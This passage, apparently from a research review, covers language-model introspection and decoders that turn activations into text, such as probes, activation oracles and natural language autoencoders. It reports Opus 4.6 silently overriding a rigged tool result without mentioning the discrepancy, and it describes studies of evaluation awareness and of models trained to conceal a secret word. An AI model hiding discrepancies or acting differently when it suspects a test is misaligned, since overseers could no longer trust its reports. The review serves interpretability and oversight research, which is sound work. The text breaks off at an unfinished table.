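The probe reached 37.2% even before training, when the weights were random. Attention carries traces of a large disturbance to later tokens whether or not the model has learned to use them. The gap in the first row may therefore mean that the model had not yet learned to use the trace, rather than that something blocked a report. The gap also depends heavily on where researchers inject the direction, as the last two rows show, so a failure at one layer doesn't establish a general inability.

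As with the economic statistics, a probe can outperform a model's own answers because labelled examples teach it the scale. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested 22 models on the strength of the evidence behind medical claims, using four grades from high to very low. Linear probes recovered the grades with a median AUROC of 0.718, while the models' stated grades were at chance. But 96% of the graded claims came from a database of trials, and their grades depended on how each trial ranked within that database, which a model reading one claim could not know. Much of the signal also came from the wording of the claims. The models' answers were also first-order readouts rather than self-descriptions, because the question was about a medical claim.

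### Asking models to rate their mood

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, tested whether models can report continuous states that arise in ordinary conversation, without injections or special training. They studied eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played a human user. Sixty topics were everyday ones, such as planning a move to a new city, and Martorell and Bianchi wrote the other 40 to bring out particular moods.

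After each reply, the researchers added a question to a copy of the conversation, such as how happy the model was on a scale from 0 to 9. The original conversation continued without the question, so earlier ratings could not influence later ones. Models often repeat the same few digits, so the researchers used the probability p(i) of each digit i to calculate an average:

rating = Σ i · p(i)

In one conversation, for example, Llama 3.1 8B answered "5" and its rating was 5.29.

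They compared these ratings with four probes, for sad versus happy, bored versus interested, distracted versus focused, and planning versus impulsive. To build each probe, they had the model answer 20–24 neutral questions under two opposite instructions, such as to be sad or to be happy. For each coordinate of the activations, they divided the difference between the two averages by the typical variance:

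v = (average when happy − average when sad) / ½(variance when happy + variance when sad)

They scaled v to length 1 and used it to score activations at three places. The first score was an average over the reply before the question. The second came from the token where the answer begins, and the third from the token where the next ordinary reply begins in the original conversation, without the question.

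Where the link between probe and rating was positive and statistically significant, the probe score taken before the question explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings. The score taken after the question explained 13.6%. If both quantities are roughly Gaussian, the formula for FVE converts these figures to about 0.015 and 0.1 bits per rating. A rating on a ten-digit scale could carry up to 3.3 bits. The 13.6% figure may overstate the link, because the second score comes from the same computation that produces the rating and could partly reflect the chosen number.

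Asking the model for a rating changed the probed state. At the start of the answer, the average score was about 3 standard deviations away from its value at the start of an ordinary reply. The scores also bunched together, with a typical spread only a fifth as large as without the question, so conversations that had produced quite different scores looked similar just before the model gave its rating. A constant shift alone would do little harm, since ratings could still rise and fall with the original state.

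The model could in principle still read the earlier state through attention, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that it does. They contrast this with stated confidence in an answer, which other researchers have traced to a representation that forms while the model writes the answer and persists until someone asks how confident the model is.

Someone who reads only the text also misses much of the graded information. The most likely digit varied little, with an entropy of 0.53–1.06 bits depending on the concept. The table shows how well three versions of the rating correlated with the probe score after the question.

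| Concept | Most likely digit | Digit sampled at random | Average over all digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Interest | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Focus | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Impulsivity | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The average rating did best for all four concepts, but estimating it requires asking the model many times or looking at its probabilities.

Ratings were not specific to the state in the question either. A rating often followed the probe for another concept more closely than the probe for its own. The four ratings also tended to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.23, although the four probe scores did not. The models' ratings of their own mood resembled their ratings of the user's mood, with associations of 0.27–0.38, compared with 0.31–0.44 when the question asked about "the assistant" instead of "you". The ratings may largely reflect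 the general tone of the conversation.

These problems persisted in larger models. Within the Llama and Gemma families, the link between the ratings and the model's state before the question did not change with size. Larger models' ratings distinguished better between the model's own mood and the user's, and between different concepts, but they did not match the corresponding probes any more closely.

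An earlier version of the study, by Martorell alone, reported stronger results. It used 40 conversations per model and found that probe scores from before the question explained up to 93% of the variation in one rating from Llama 3.1 8B. The results may differ because the current version adjusts for the turn number. If ratings and probe scores both drift as a conversation goes on, they will correlate even if the ratings do not track the state at any given turn.

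### Whether the probes measure the right state

A low correlation between self-ratings and probe readings could be due to flaws in the probes. Martorell and Bianchi built the probes from replies that models wrote under instructions to be happy or sad, so the probes may measure a happy or sad tone. A model asked how happy it is could be reporting something else, and a low correlation would then show only that the two measures differ. The researchers also trained the probes on single replies, which may make them less accurate in long conversations.

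Martorell and Bianchi accept that the probes may measure expressed mood rather than an internal state independent of the conversation. They answer that a rating is a poor measure if it doesn't even track the mood of the model's last reply. When they tested the probes, all 32 directions, one for each combination of model and concept, separated new texts as intended, and steering along them generally changed the models' behaviour in the expected way. A few directions were weaker, such as those for impulsivity in the smallest Llama and in Qwen.

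Steering along these directions also changed the ratings, so the ratings depend at least partly on what the probes measure. But this doesn't show that the model was describing its own state, because steering towards happiness could make it rate anything as happier. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a study of injected pain states in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, controls for this by having the model also judge, under the same steering, the emotional tone of a passage that it reads as someone else's. Self-reports count as evidence that the model is describing itself only if steering affects them more than it affects these judgements. The study concluded that the models do not report injected pain.

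These checks test whether the probes work, but they can't establish what the right rating would have been. If a model has no state that corresponds to "how happy you are right now", no rating could be accurate. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking for a number tied to a known activation. If they set an activation to 110° on the weekday circle, they would at least know which angle a correct report should contain.

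## How activation-to-language decoders work

A model must access the relevant part of its activation before it can report an angle on its own weekday circle. An activation-to-language decoder instead receives the activation directly as input. The decoder is usually a copy of the model under study, called the target model. The three main families of decoders differ in how researchers train them.

| Family | What goes in | What supervises the training | What comes out |
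|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | An activation and a prompt | Nothing, because there is no training | A continuation of the prompt |
| Question answering | One or more activations and a question | Known answers | An answer |
| Natural language autoencoder | An activation | A second model's attempt to rebuild the activation from the text | A free description |

### Patching an activation into a prompt

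In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) run a model on one text and copy one of its activations. They then run the model on a second prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", and replace the activation at "X" with the copied one. When they decoded the last word of "Alexander the Great" layer by layer, the output referred first to Great Britain, then to the Great Depression and only later to Alexander.

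*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) uses a prompt that asks for a summary of a message and inserts the activation where the message should be. In a text-based game, this method recovered 60–80% of the information about objects' states, roughly as much as a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

The output can contain more than the activation did, because the layers after the patch may add information of their own. A model that has written "Mount Everest" may go on to call it a popular tourist attraction, whether or not the activation contained that. Chen and colleagues therefore score each word by how much the activation raised its probability:

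relevance = P(word | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

A word that would have followed anyway scores close to zero.

A model that hasn't been trained to decode activations has also never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) compared decoders for Qwen3 4B by how closely their answers matched the wording of reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Patchscopes and SelfIE, which don't train the decoder, both scored about 0.06, while two decoders trained to answer questions scored 0.20 and 0.24.

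### Training on questions with known answers

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) created training data by placing an instruction, such as "talk like a pirate", before an ordinary prompt. A GPT model wrote questions and answers about the instruction. They then trained a decoder, which was a copy of the target model, to give those answers from the target model's activations. The decoder never receives the instruction, so it has to rely on its traces in the activations.

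Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle receives a layer number, one or more placeholder tokens and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the target's activation v to the activation h at the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the length of h, so the oracle receives the direction of v but not its length. The oracle's roughly one million training examples include questions about instructions and yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive. In a third task, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that come before or after the activations, which lets researchers make training data from any text.

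One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracle had not been trained on activations from any of these versions.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that many of the oracles' answers were too vague to be proved wrong, and that when asked for specifics, the oracles confidently made up details. They had not learned to express uncertainty, so they often gave an answer even when they had little information.

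### Natural language autoencoders

Question-answering decoders can learn only from activations whose contents researchers already know something about. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the known answers with the activation itself. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models:

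- The **verbalizer** is a copy of the target model. It receives a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one token, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
- The **reconstructor** is a copy of the target's layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads only the description, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its last activation into an estimate of the original.

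The researchers scale every activation h to length 1. If ĥ is the reconstruction, the training loss is the average squared error:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

They compare this with the error from always guessing the mean activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.64, a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.75 corresponds to an error of 0.16. When the original and the reconstruction both have length 1, they typically point about 23° apart. The FVE doesn't show which features account for that difference.

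Training has two stages:

1. **Warm start.** Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbalizer writes new descriptions and earns a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes to the original. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its earlier wording. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. The final FVE is 0.6–0.8.

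Some early runs without a warm start degenerated into garbled text even as FVE rose. The text is therefore readable largely because of the summaries and the penalty, since the reconstruction error doesn't measure readability.

The text also doesn't have to describe a shape for the reconstruction error to be low. The reconstructor can learn where the weekday circle lies and store this in its weights. The word "Wednesday" is then enough for it to produce the right point. The text has to carry the value, but not the similarity structure or the embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs currently give no insight into the geometry of representations.

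### Checks on meaning

A verbalizer and reconstructor trained together could develop a private code, in which the words of the descriptions lose their ordinary meaning. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Condensing a description to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but condensing also removes information.

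Editing the description of an activation can also change what the target model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new endings were incoherent.

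### Right themes and invented details

NLA descriptions often include invented details. For example, a description of a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. In the Opus 4.6 descriptions, about 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% about details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

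Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although that difference might suggest it would fall. Lek, Xia and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models and found that confabulation got worse (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026). Their index, which combined unsupported claims and writing defects, rose along with FVE (correlations of 0.78–0.96). They counted claims the text didn't support as well as claims it contradicted, which may partly explain the different result.

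By this measure, more than 75% of the claims from the four NLAs that Anthropic released were unsupported or contradicted. Yet a reader model that saw only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten options 97–99% of the time. One of the passages gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicates that the passage reveals a real name, but it gives three wrong ones, "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Parts of these names resemble "Grizzell", which may help the reconstructor.

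Šekrst and Geld (2026) conclude in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds that a claim's effect on the reconstruction can differ from its importance to the target model.

Squared error can also fail to reward true information. For vectors of length 1, Lek and colleagues show that the lowest possible expected error after reading a description z is

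2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of the activations that the description leaves possible. Suppose that an activation points up, down, left or right with equal probability. The average of the four is zero, so the error is 2. Saying "left or right" rules out half the options, but these two also average to zero, so the error is still 2. Saying "up or right" rules out just as many and lowers the error to 0.59. By the same reasoning, a verbalizer earns nothing for saying that an activation lies somewhere on a circle centred at zero, unless it also narrows down where.

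Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, has the reconstructor use the description to remove noise from a copy of the activation. This can reward information such as "left or right". Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in confabulation.

### Starting from false summaries

Lek and colleagues also cite a study in which researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, one starting from ordinary summaries by Claude and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. The different starting summaries led to similar FVE but very different levels of plausibility.

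| Starting summaries | Final FVE | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning removed useless wording but did not replace false claims with true ones. When every starting summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared within the first 12% of training. Training also made the ordinary NLA's output less plausible.

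The false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been most of what the reconstructor needed. An NLA that started from only the part of each summary about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. These results come from one small model, and the Opus 4.6 NLA made a much higher share of correct claims despite a lower FVE of 0.61. Even so, a high FVE is not enough to show that a description is true.

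### Whether decoders reveal more than the input text

Even a true description may reflect only the target model's input text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using factual questions from earlier studies, such as naming a country's currency. A LatentQA decoder for Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly from activations, the same share as the ordinary model given the original text. Patchscopes answered 38% correctly. The researchers also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations, and answering from this recovered text often worked about as well as decoding. A decoder could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

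To separate what the target model had learned from what the decoder had learned, Li and colleagues trained a target model on invented facts about invented people. The decoders, which had not been trained on these facts, got none of them right. When the researchers instead trained only the decoder on the facts, the LatentQA decoder gave answers matching them 12–45% of the time, depending on the kind of fact. It was evidently giving answers from its own training as if they came from the activations.

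Karvonen and colleagues got better results on a similar test, in which fictional people had real foods, sports and countries as attributes. Their oracles identified about 14% of the attributes in open models and 35% in Claude Haiku 3.5 from activations for little more than a name. Untrained decoders for the open models identified about 5%. The facts about these people were in neither the input text nor the oracles' training data, so some information must have come from the target model's activations. The secret-word results support the same conclusion.

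In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing tested attributes that are implicit in a text but that a model may not state when asked. They asked Qwen3 8B for a blogger's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text contained clues that a stronger model could use. The decoder revealed information that Qwen had not reported, though training may also have made the decoder better at inferring such attributes.

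### Improved decoders in late 2026

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, the verbalizer also receives activations from 28 layers and a weighted summary of earlier positions. A short final training phase, in which a judge model rewards true claims and penalises false ones, made the descriptions substantially more accurate. Using the judge throughout training made them vague and hedged. Longer training on reconstruction improved the reconstructions but made the descriptions less informative about the period of a book and the method behind a mathematical answer.

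In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) made four changes to activation oracles. They wrote new training questions about the target model's own reasoning, added more text generated by that model, supplied activations from five layers instead of one, and injected them more strongly. On their benchmark, where 0 is chance, the average score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. Answers became more specific, and the stronger injection raised the score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%.

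Repeated sampling improves accuracy further. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases had such an answer. Oracles also do better with more activations. When asked why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last activation and 2.10 from the last 50. The 2.10 was higher than Qwen3 8B's own score when it answered from the full text.

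The improved oracles' answers still often contain made-up details. Researchers can often get the same information by reading the target model's written reasoning. Oracles given extra training on narrow tasks consistently failed to outperform simple linear probes.

An oracle's text can also omit information that the oracle has extracted. On a yes-or-no task about flattery, the original Qwen oracle answered "No" so often that its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. Yet the relative probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No" separated the two kinds of case with an AUROC of 0.83. As with the models' ratings of their own mood, much of the graded information was in the probabilities rather than the word the model produced.

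## What decoders do with numbers and other continuous quantities

In NLA descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations, claims about themes were much more reliable than claims about details, and a quantity is nearly always a detail. No published results show how well decoders read positions on a feature manifold, so the best guide is how well they read ordinary numbers, dates and degrees of belief.

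### The precomputed answer 491

Auditors asked Opus 4.6 to use a code-running tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model still reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later went back to that answer.

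They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem, before the tool had returned anything. When the model wrote its answer, it attended more strongly to this earlier result than to the tool's output, where a feature for "ends in 92" was active.

Without this check, the description would have been weak evidence, because the verbalizer is a copy of Opus 4.6 and could have recovered the problem from the activation and solved it itself. The graph indicates that the target model had computed at least the last two digits. It doesn't confirm the 4, and one problem can't show how often descriptions contain the right number.

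### How often the right number appears

A larger test used the NLAs that Anthropic released for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models had to answer competition maths problems without writing out any steps. The NLAs described the last activation before the answer. The table covers the 123 easiest problems, of which each model got 45 right. "Singled out" means a reader could tell with reasonable confidence which number the model was about to give.

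| Model's answer | Description mentions it | Description singles it out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, right | 84% | 42% |
| Gemma, wrong | 47% | 0% |
| Llama, right | 78% | 44% |
| Llama, wrong | 38% | 10% |

Many descriptions end with a string of candidates, such as "20" or "28" or "24", so a mention alone means little. We would expect the gap between right and wrong answers if the verbalizers had solved some of the problems themselves. But the gap may also arise because the models had not yet settled on their wrong answers by the layer the NLAs read, about two-thirds of the way through. In a small test on Gemma, linear probes at that layer predicted the first token of the answer no better than always guessing "1".

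The decoders also changed numbers from the problems. For a problem about how many 24-cent cans of soup someone can buy for a dollar, the description of Gemma's activation referred to dividing a dollar by 25 cents, and an activation oracle for Qwen3 8B also described 25-cent pieces. Both texts included the right answer, 4. When only the price varied between problems, the NLAs for Gemma, Llama and Qwen2.5 7B all produced reconstructions that were further from the true activations than the set's average was. Gemma's reconstructions did change with the price, while Qwen2.5's seemed not to.

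Other tests use broad categories. Bazzani and Mossing sorted bloggers into ages 10–19, 20–29 and 30 or over, and books into the periods 1700–1780, 1780–1860 and 1860–1920. Dating a 1779 book to 1781 would count as an error, but dating it to 1700 would not. On maths problems, they checked for a plausible technique, such as "using Vieta's formula", rather than for intermediate values.

The benchmark by Bauer and colleagues includes a task in which the oracle has to name the numbers in an equation from the equation's activations. Those numbers are in the input text, however, so an oracle could succeed by recovering the nearby text and answering from that, which *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls text inversion. A character count would be a harder test because it isn't written in the input.

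None of these tests reports the size of the errors. If the correct number is 491, a description that gives 492 counts as just as wrong as one that gives 12. No published study seems to report a decoder's average error in years, characters or degrees, or to have tested a decoder on map coordinates.

### Degrees of belief and strength

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues come closest to measuring a graded state in their work on evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that someone is testing it. They took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any description mentioned a test or benchmark. Steering Opus 4.6 towards evaluation awareness raised the share of aware transcripts on all six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. When they varied the steering strength in a separate experiment, the share fell steadily as the steering grew stronger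 in all three evaluations that started with more than a trace of awareness.

The descriptions therefore respond to the strength of the state, but the response is in how often they mention a test, not in any amount they state. The resulting percentage isn't a probability that the model holds, as the researchers point out. Suppose that each description independently has a chance p of mentioning a test. The chance of flagging the transcript is then

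1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

which is 39% for p = 1% and 92% for p = 5%. The choice of 50 tokens thus has a large effect on the result.

The training data may also discourage exact probabilities. The instructions for writing an NLA's starting summaries recommend words such as "often" and "typically" where the next text is uncertain, and the verbalizer tends to keep that style.

In another experiment, a system prompt offered Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. The model gave even numbers more often when the reward was larger. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and steering with the difference between the original and edited versions produced more odd answers. Editing the size of the reward, rather than its sign, would test whether the text can also convey the amount.

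Bazzani and Mossing injected 58 concepts into Qwen3 8B at several strengths, and a judge decided whether each of the NLA's descriptions was noticeably about the injected concept. This shows how strong an injection must be before the concept appears in the description, but not whether the description reflects the difference between a moderate injection and a strong one.

### What a reconstruction loss rewards

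An NLA learns to mention whatever helps the reconstructor, and the benefit of mentioning a quantity depends on how much of the variance it accounts for. Let s be the share of the total variance in the plane of the weekday circle. An error in that plane then lowers the FVE by

s × (average squared error in the plane / variance in the plane)

The ideal circle has a radius of 1 and a variance of 1. If the description omits the day, the best guess is the centre of the circle, which gives a squared error of 1. If it names a day, suppose the reconstructor places the point exactly at that day's position. The table compares a plane with 1% of the variance and one with 50%.

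| Description | Squared error in the plane | Loss of FVE at 1% | Loss of FVE at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neighbouring day | 0.75 | 0.008 | 0.38 |
| No day | 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| Two days off | 2.45 | 0.024 | 1.22 |
| Three days off | 3.80 | 0.038 | 1.90 |

If the day of the week accounts for 1% of the variance, losing it entirely would lower the fraction of variance explained (FVE) from 0.75 to 0.74. The average drop during training would be even smaller, because most tokens are not weekdays. If the 1% applies only to weekday tokens and one token in 1,000 is a weekday, the average drop is about 0.00001.

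Such a small gain is also hard to detect. Bazzani and Mossing have the verbalizer write eight descriptions of each activation and reward each one relative to the others. If FVE varies by 0.05 across the descriptions for unrelated reasons, the 0.01 gained by naming the right day will often not change which one scores best.

A weekday has the advantage of taking only one word to name. Claude's starting summaries must also describe the very end of the text, so a verbalizer will probably learn to name a weekday that has just appeared, regardless of how much of the variance it accounts for. The summaries are unlikely to teach the verbalizer to report character counts, since Claude has little reason to include them.

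Such neglect may explain why, with longer training, Bazzani and Mossing's descriptions became less informative about books' periods and mathematical methods. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information may do too little to improve reconstruction. They also trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that read activations from 12 positions reached about 0.8, so much of that score can be obtained from nearby words alone.

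If the shape instead accounted for 50% of the variance, omitting the day would lower FVE by 0.50, and training would strongly favour naming it. But published figures can make a shape's share of the variance seem larger than it is. Six components capture 95% of the variance in Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-count curve, but only after the activations at each count are averaged. Averaging removes most of the other information in the activations, whereas an NLA has to reconstruct individual activations, which still contain it.

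A reconstruction loss can teach a decoder to name the right region of a shape, but it gives almost no further reward for the exact position, even when the shape accounts for much of the variance. On the circle with 100 positions, a description that gives only the right range of ten, such as "30–39", lets the reconstructor recover about 97% of the circle's variance. Replacing the range with the exact position raises FVE by only 0.016 if the circle holds half of the total variance, and by 0.0003 if it holds 1%.

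### Which wrong numbers cost the most

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction rewards closeness in activation space rather than truth. They point out that when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted false claims from descriptions, reconstruction suffered more if the claims were related to the text than if they were unrelated, so a false but related claim can help the reconstructor. The trend was noisy, and nobody has repeated the test specifically with numbers.

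Some credit for near misses is useful for quantities, because a date off by a year is better than one off by a century. But the numbers closest in value may not be the closest in activation space. Suppose the circles of the number helix, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, all have radius 1, and ignore the linear term. Being off by one then gives a squared error of 5.77, while being off by ten gives only 0.38, so the loss would penalise 37 in place of 36 about 15 times as heavily as 46 in place of 36. An NLA trained on such activations might learn the last digit before the tens digit, and its most common errors could be multiples of ten.

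Averaging the numerical errors would hide this pattern, so researchers would need to look at the individual errors, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did for GPT-J's addition.

### What question-and-answer training adds

Training a decoder on questions avoids the problem of variance. The decoder gets the same credit for correctly answering "Which day is it?" whether the weekday plane accounts for 1% of the variance or 50%. The question also specifies which property to report, so the decoder doesn't have to choose between the day and everything else that could go in a short description.

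What a decoder learns depends on the kinds of answer in its training data. Most of the questions used to train Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles are answered with a category, such as "Formal and professional" for an assistant's tone, or with a yes or no. The oracles are also trained to predict nearby text, which involves numbers but gives them no particular practice at estimating an amount that the text doesn't state.

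An oracle trained this way may round a value to the nearest familiar word. If its training answers divide the day into "morning", "afternoon" and "evening", they don't teach it to distinguish 9:10 from 9:40. The change from 24 to 25 cents could be rounding to a familiar coin, or the decoders may have recovered the text imperfectly.

Using numbers as answers solves only part of the problem. The usual training loss for a written answer is

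−log P(correct answer)

If the correct count is 43, this loss depends only on the probability of "43". Moving the remaining probability from 97 to 44 doesn't lower the loss, although 44 is a much better estimate. Models that write numbers one digit at a time get partial credit for a correct first digit, but they get the same credit for 49 as for 44. Researchers could instead penalise the squared numerical error, or average all possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, as Martorell and Bianchi did with mood ratings.

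Bauer and colleagues also found that the answers in the question set many oracles use are often hard to retrieve from the activations, which may teach an oracle to guess. For a quantity, a good guess is a typical value, so an oracle that always answered "about 40 characters" could be close fairly often without reading the count. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) makes the related point that such decoders mix reading an activation with answering from prior knowledge.

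A wrong answer doesn't show that the quantity is missing from the activation either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether an oracle can turn it into the intended answer, and calls the latter AO-verbalizability. A linear probe can help check whether the quantity is there. Even oracles trained on narrow tasks did no better than linear probes, so a probe also seems the better choice for reading a single known quantity. It takes less compute and returns a continuous value.

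### Differences without amounts

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs can describe combinations of activations that no single text produced. They used word analogies such as king − man + woman, which should give "queen". At the word's own position, 80–87% of the descriptions named the expected word, depending on the model, and almost none named the subtracted one. Among analogies where the second added word alone never led to the expected answer, the rate was still 77–82%.

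NLAs can therefore follow a change of direction in activation space, an ability they would also need to report movement along a curve. However, the scoring was all or nothing, so a description of "dancer" did not count as a mention of "dance". The test also included no analogies with an answer halfway between two words.

The method also removes the size of a difference, because NLAs rescale every vector to the same length. If Δ is the difference between two activations, Δ and 2Δ give the verbalizer the same input, so no description can reliably distinguish them. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used a separate formula to measure how far fine-tuning had moved the activations.

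Rescaling a complete activation loses less information, because it removes only the vector's overall length. If one feature doubles in strength while the rest stay the same, the vector's direction changes, and the decoder can still detect that.

Descriptions may also omit weaker features in favor of stronger ones. The researchers compared fine-tuned models that conceal a secret word with the original models. The descriptions tended to name the word and mention concealment at different token positions. One concept may displace the other in a short description, and a quantity that accounts for little of the variance could be left out for the same reason.

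### Sending a position through text and back

A direct test would move an activation along a known curve and measure how much of the movement survives being put into text. Weekdays and character counts would make a good pair. *Spokes, not a Ring* found that the weekday ring affects behaviour in seven steps, whereas the character-count curve has many closely spaced positions that the model uses. For each curve, the test would go as follows:

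1. Fit a curve c(t) to the average activations, where t is the position.
2. Take an ordinary activation x and replace only its coordinates in the curve's subspace. If P projects onto that subspace, the new activation is x − Px + c(t).
3. Have an NLA describe the new activation several times for each value of t.
4. Reconstruct an activation x̂ from each description and find the position whose point c(t) is closest to Px̂.
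5. Plot the recovered position against the true one.

The same plot would mean different things for the two curves.

| Shape of the plot | Weekdays | Character count |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal line | The text preserves differences that the model barely uses | The text preserves the count |
| Steps | The text preserves the day, if there is one step per day | The text rounds the count |
| Flat line | The text loses the day | The text loses the count |

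A second plot should show the positions a reader infers from the descriptions alone. If the reconstructor recovers 43 from a description in which a reader finds no count, it may be relying on something other than the ordinary meaning of the words.

Changing the encoded position while leaving the surrounding text unchanged also tests for text inversion. Suppose an activation comes from character 42 and researchers change its count coordinates to those for character 80. If the decoder's description then gives a position near 80, the coordinates affected the description. A position near 42 suggests that the decoder inferred it from other information about the text.

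If a description mentions both Tuesday and Wednesday as possibilities, the best reconstruction is halfway between their two points. It has the same angle as a state that really lay between the days, but on the ideal circle it is 0.90 from the centre instead of 1. Researchers should therefore record the distance from the centre and read the descriptions as well as plotting the angle.

The choice of layer is a practical obstacle. Haiku builds its character count in the first two layers, while the released NLAs read activations from much later layers. The curve may have changed by then, so researchers would have to fit it again at the layer the NLA reads or train an NLA for an earlier one. Bazzani and Mossing's version reads many layers, so changing only one of them would make its inputs inconsistent. They avoid this in their steering tests by changing layer 12 and letting the model compute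 the later layers from the changed activations.

No published study seems to have run this test on either curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* comes closest, but it passes the character-count curve through SAE features instead of text. It rebuilds Haiku's activations from ten features and averages the results for each of 150 counts. The rebuilt curve stayed close to the original, with slight kinks near the feature directions. Usually only two or three neighbouring features were active at once, and their relative strengths determined the position between them. A description in words would have to convey those strengths, or the count itself, to reproduce the curve as closely.

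## Training models to report more, and giving them new words

Training a decoder doesn't improve the target model's own reports, because the decoder is a separate model. Some researchers have tried to improve those reports directly by training the target model on questions about its own activations. Others keep its weights fixed and add a new word to its vocabulary.

### Training on measured answers

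*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* covers three types of question about a target model. In each case, an interpretability method supplied the right answers for training:

- **Feature descriptions.** What kinds of text activate this direction? The answers were existing labels for SAE features.
- **Patching outcomes.** If this activation replaced the one at a given word, would the output change, and to what? The researchers made the replacement and recorded the result.
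- **Effects of a hint.** The target answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint. Would its answer change without the hint, and to what? The researchers deleted the hint and ran the question again.

The explainer is a copy of the target model, fine-tuned to describe the original. For the first two types, it receives the activation in place of a word's embedding, as a decoder does. The table's first row gives a judge model's average rating out of 100, and the other rows give the percentage of fully correct answers.

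| Question | Target | Trained copy of the target | Different trained model | Target without training |
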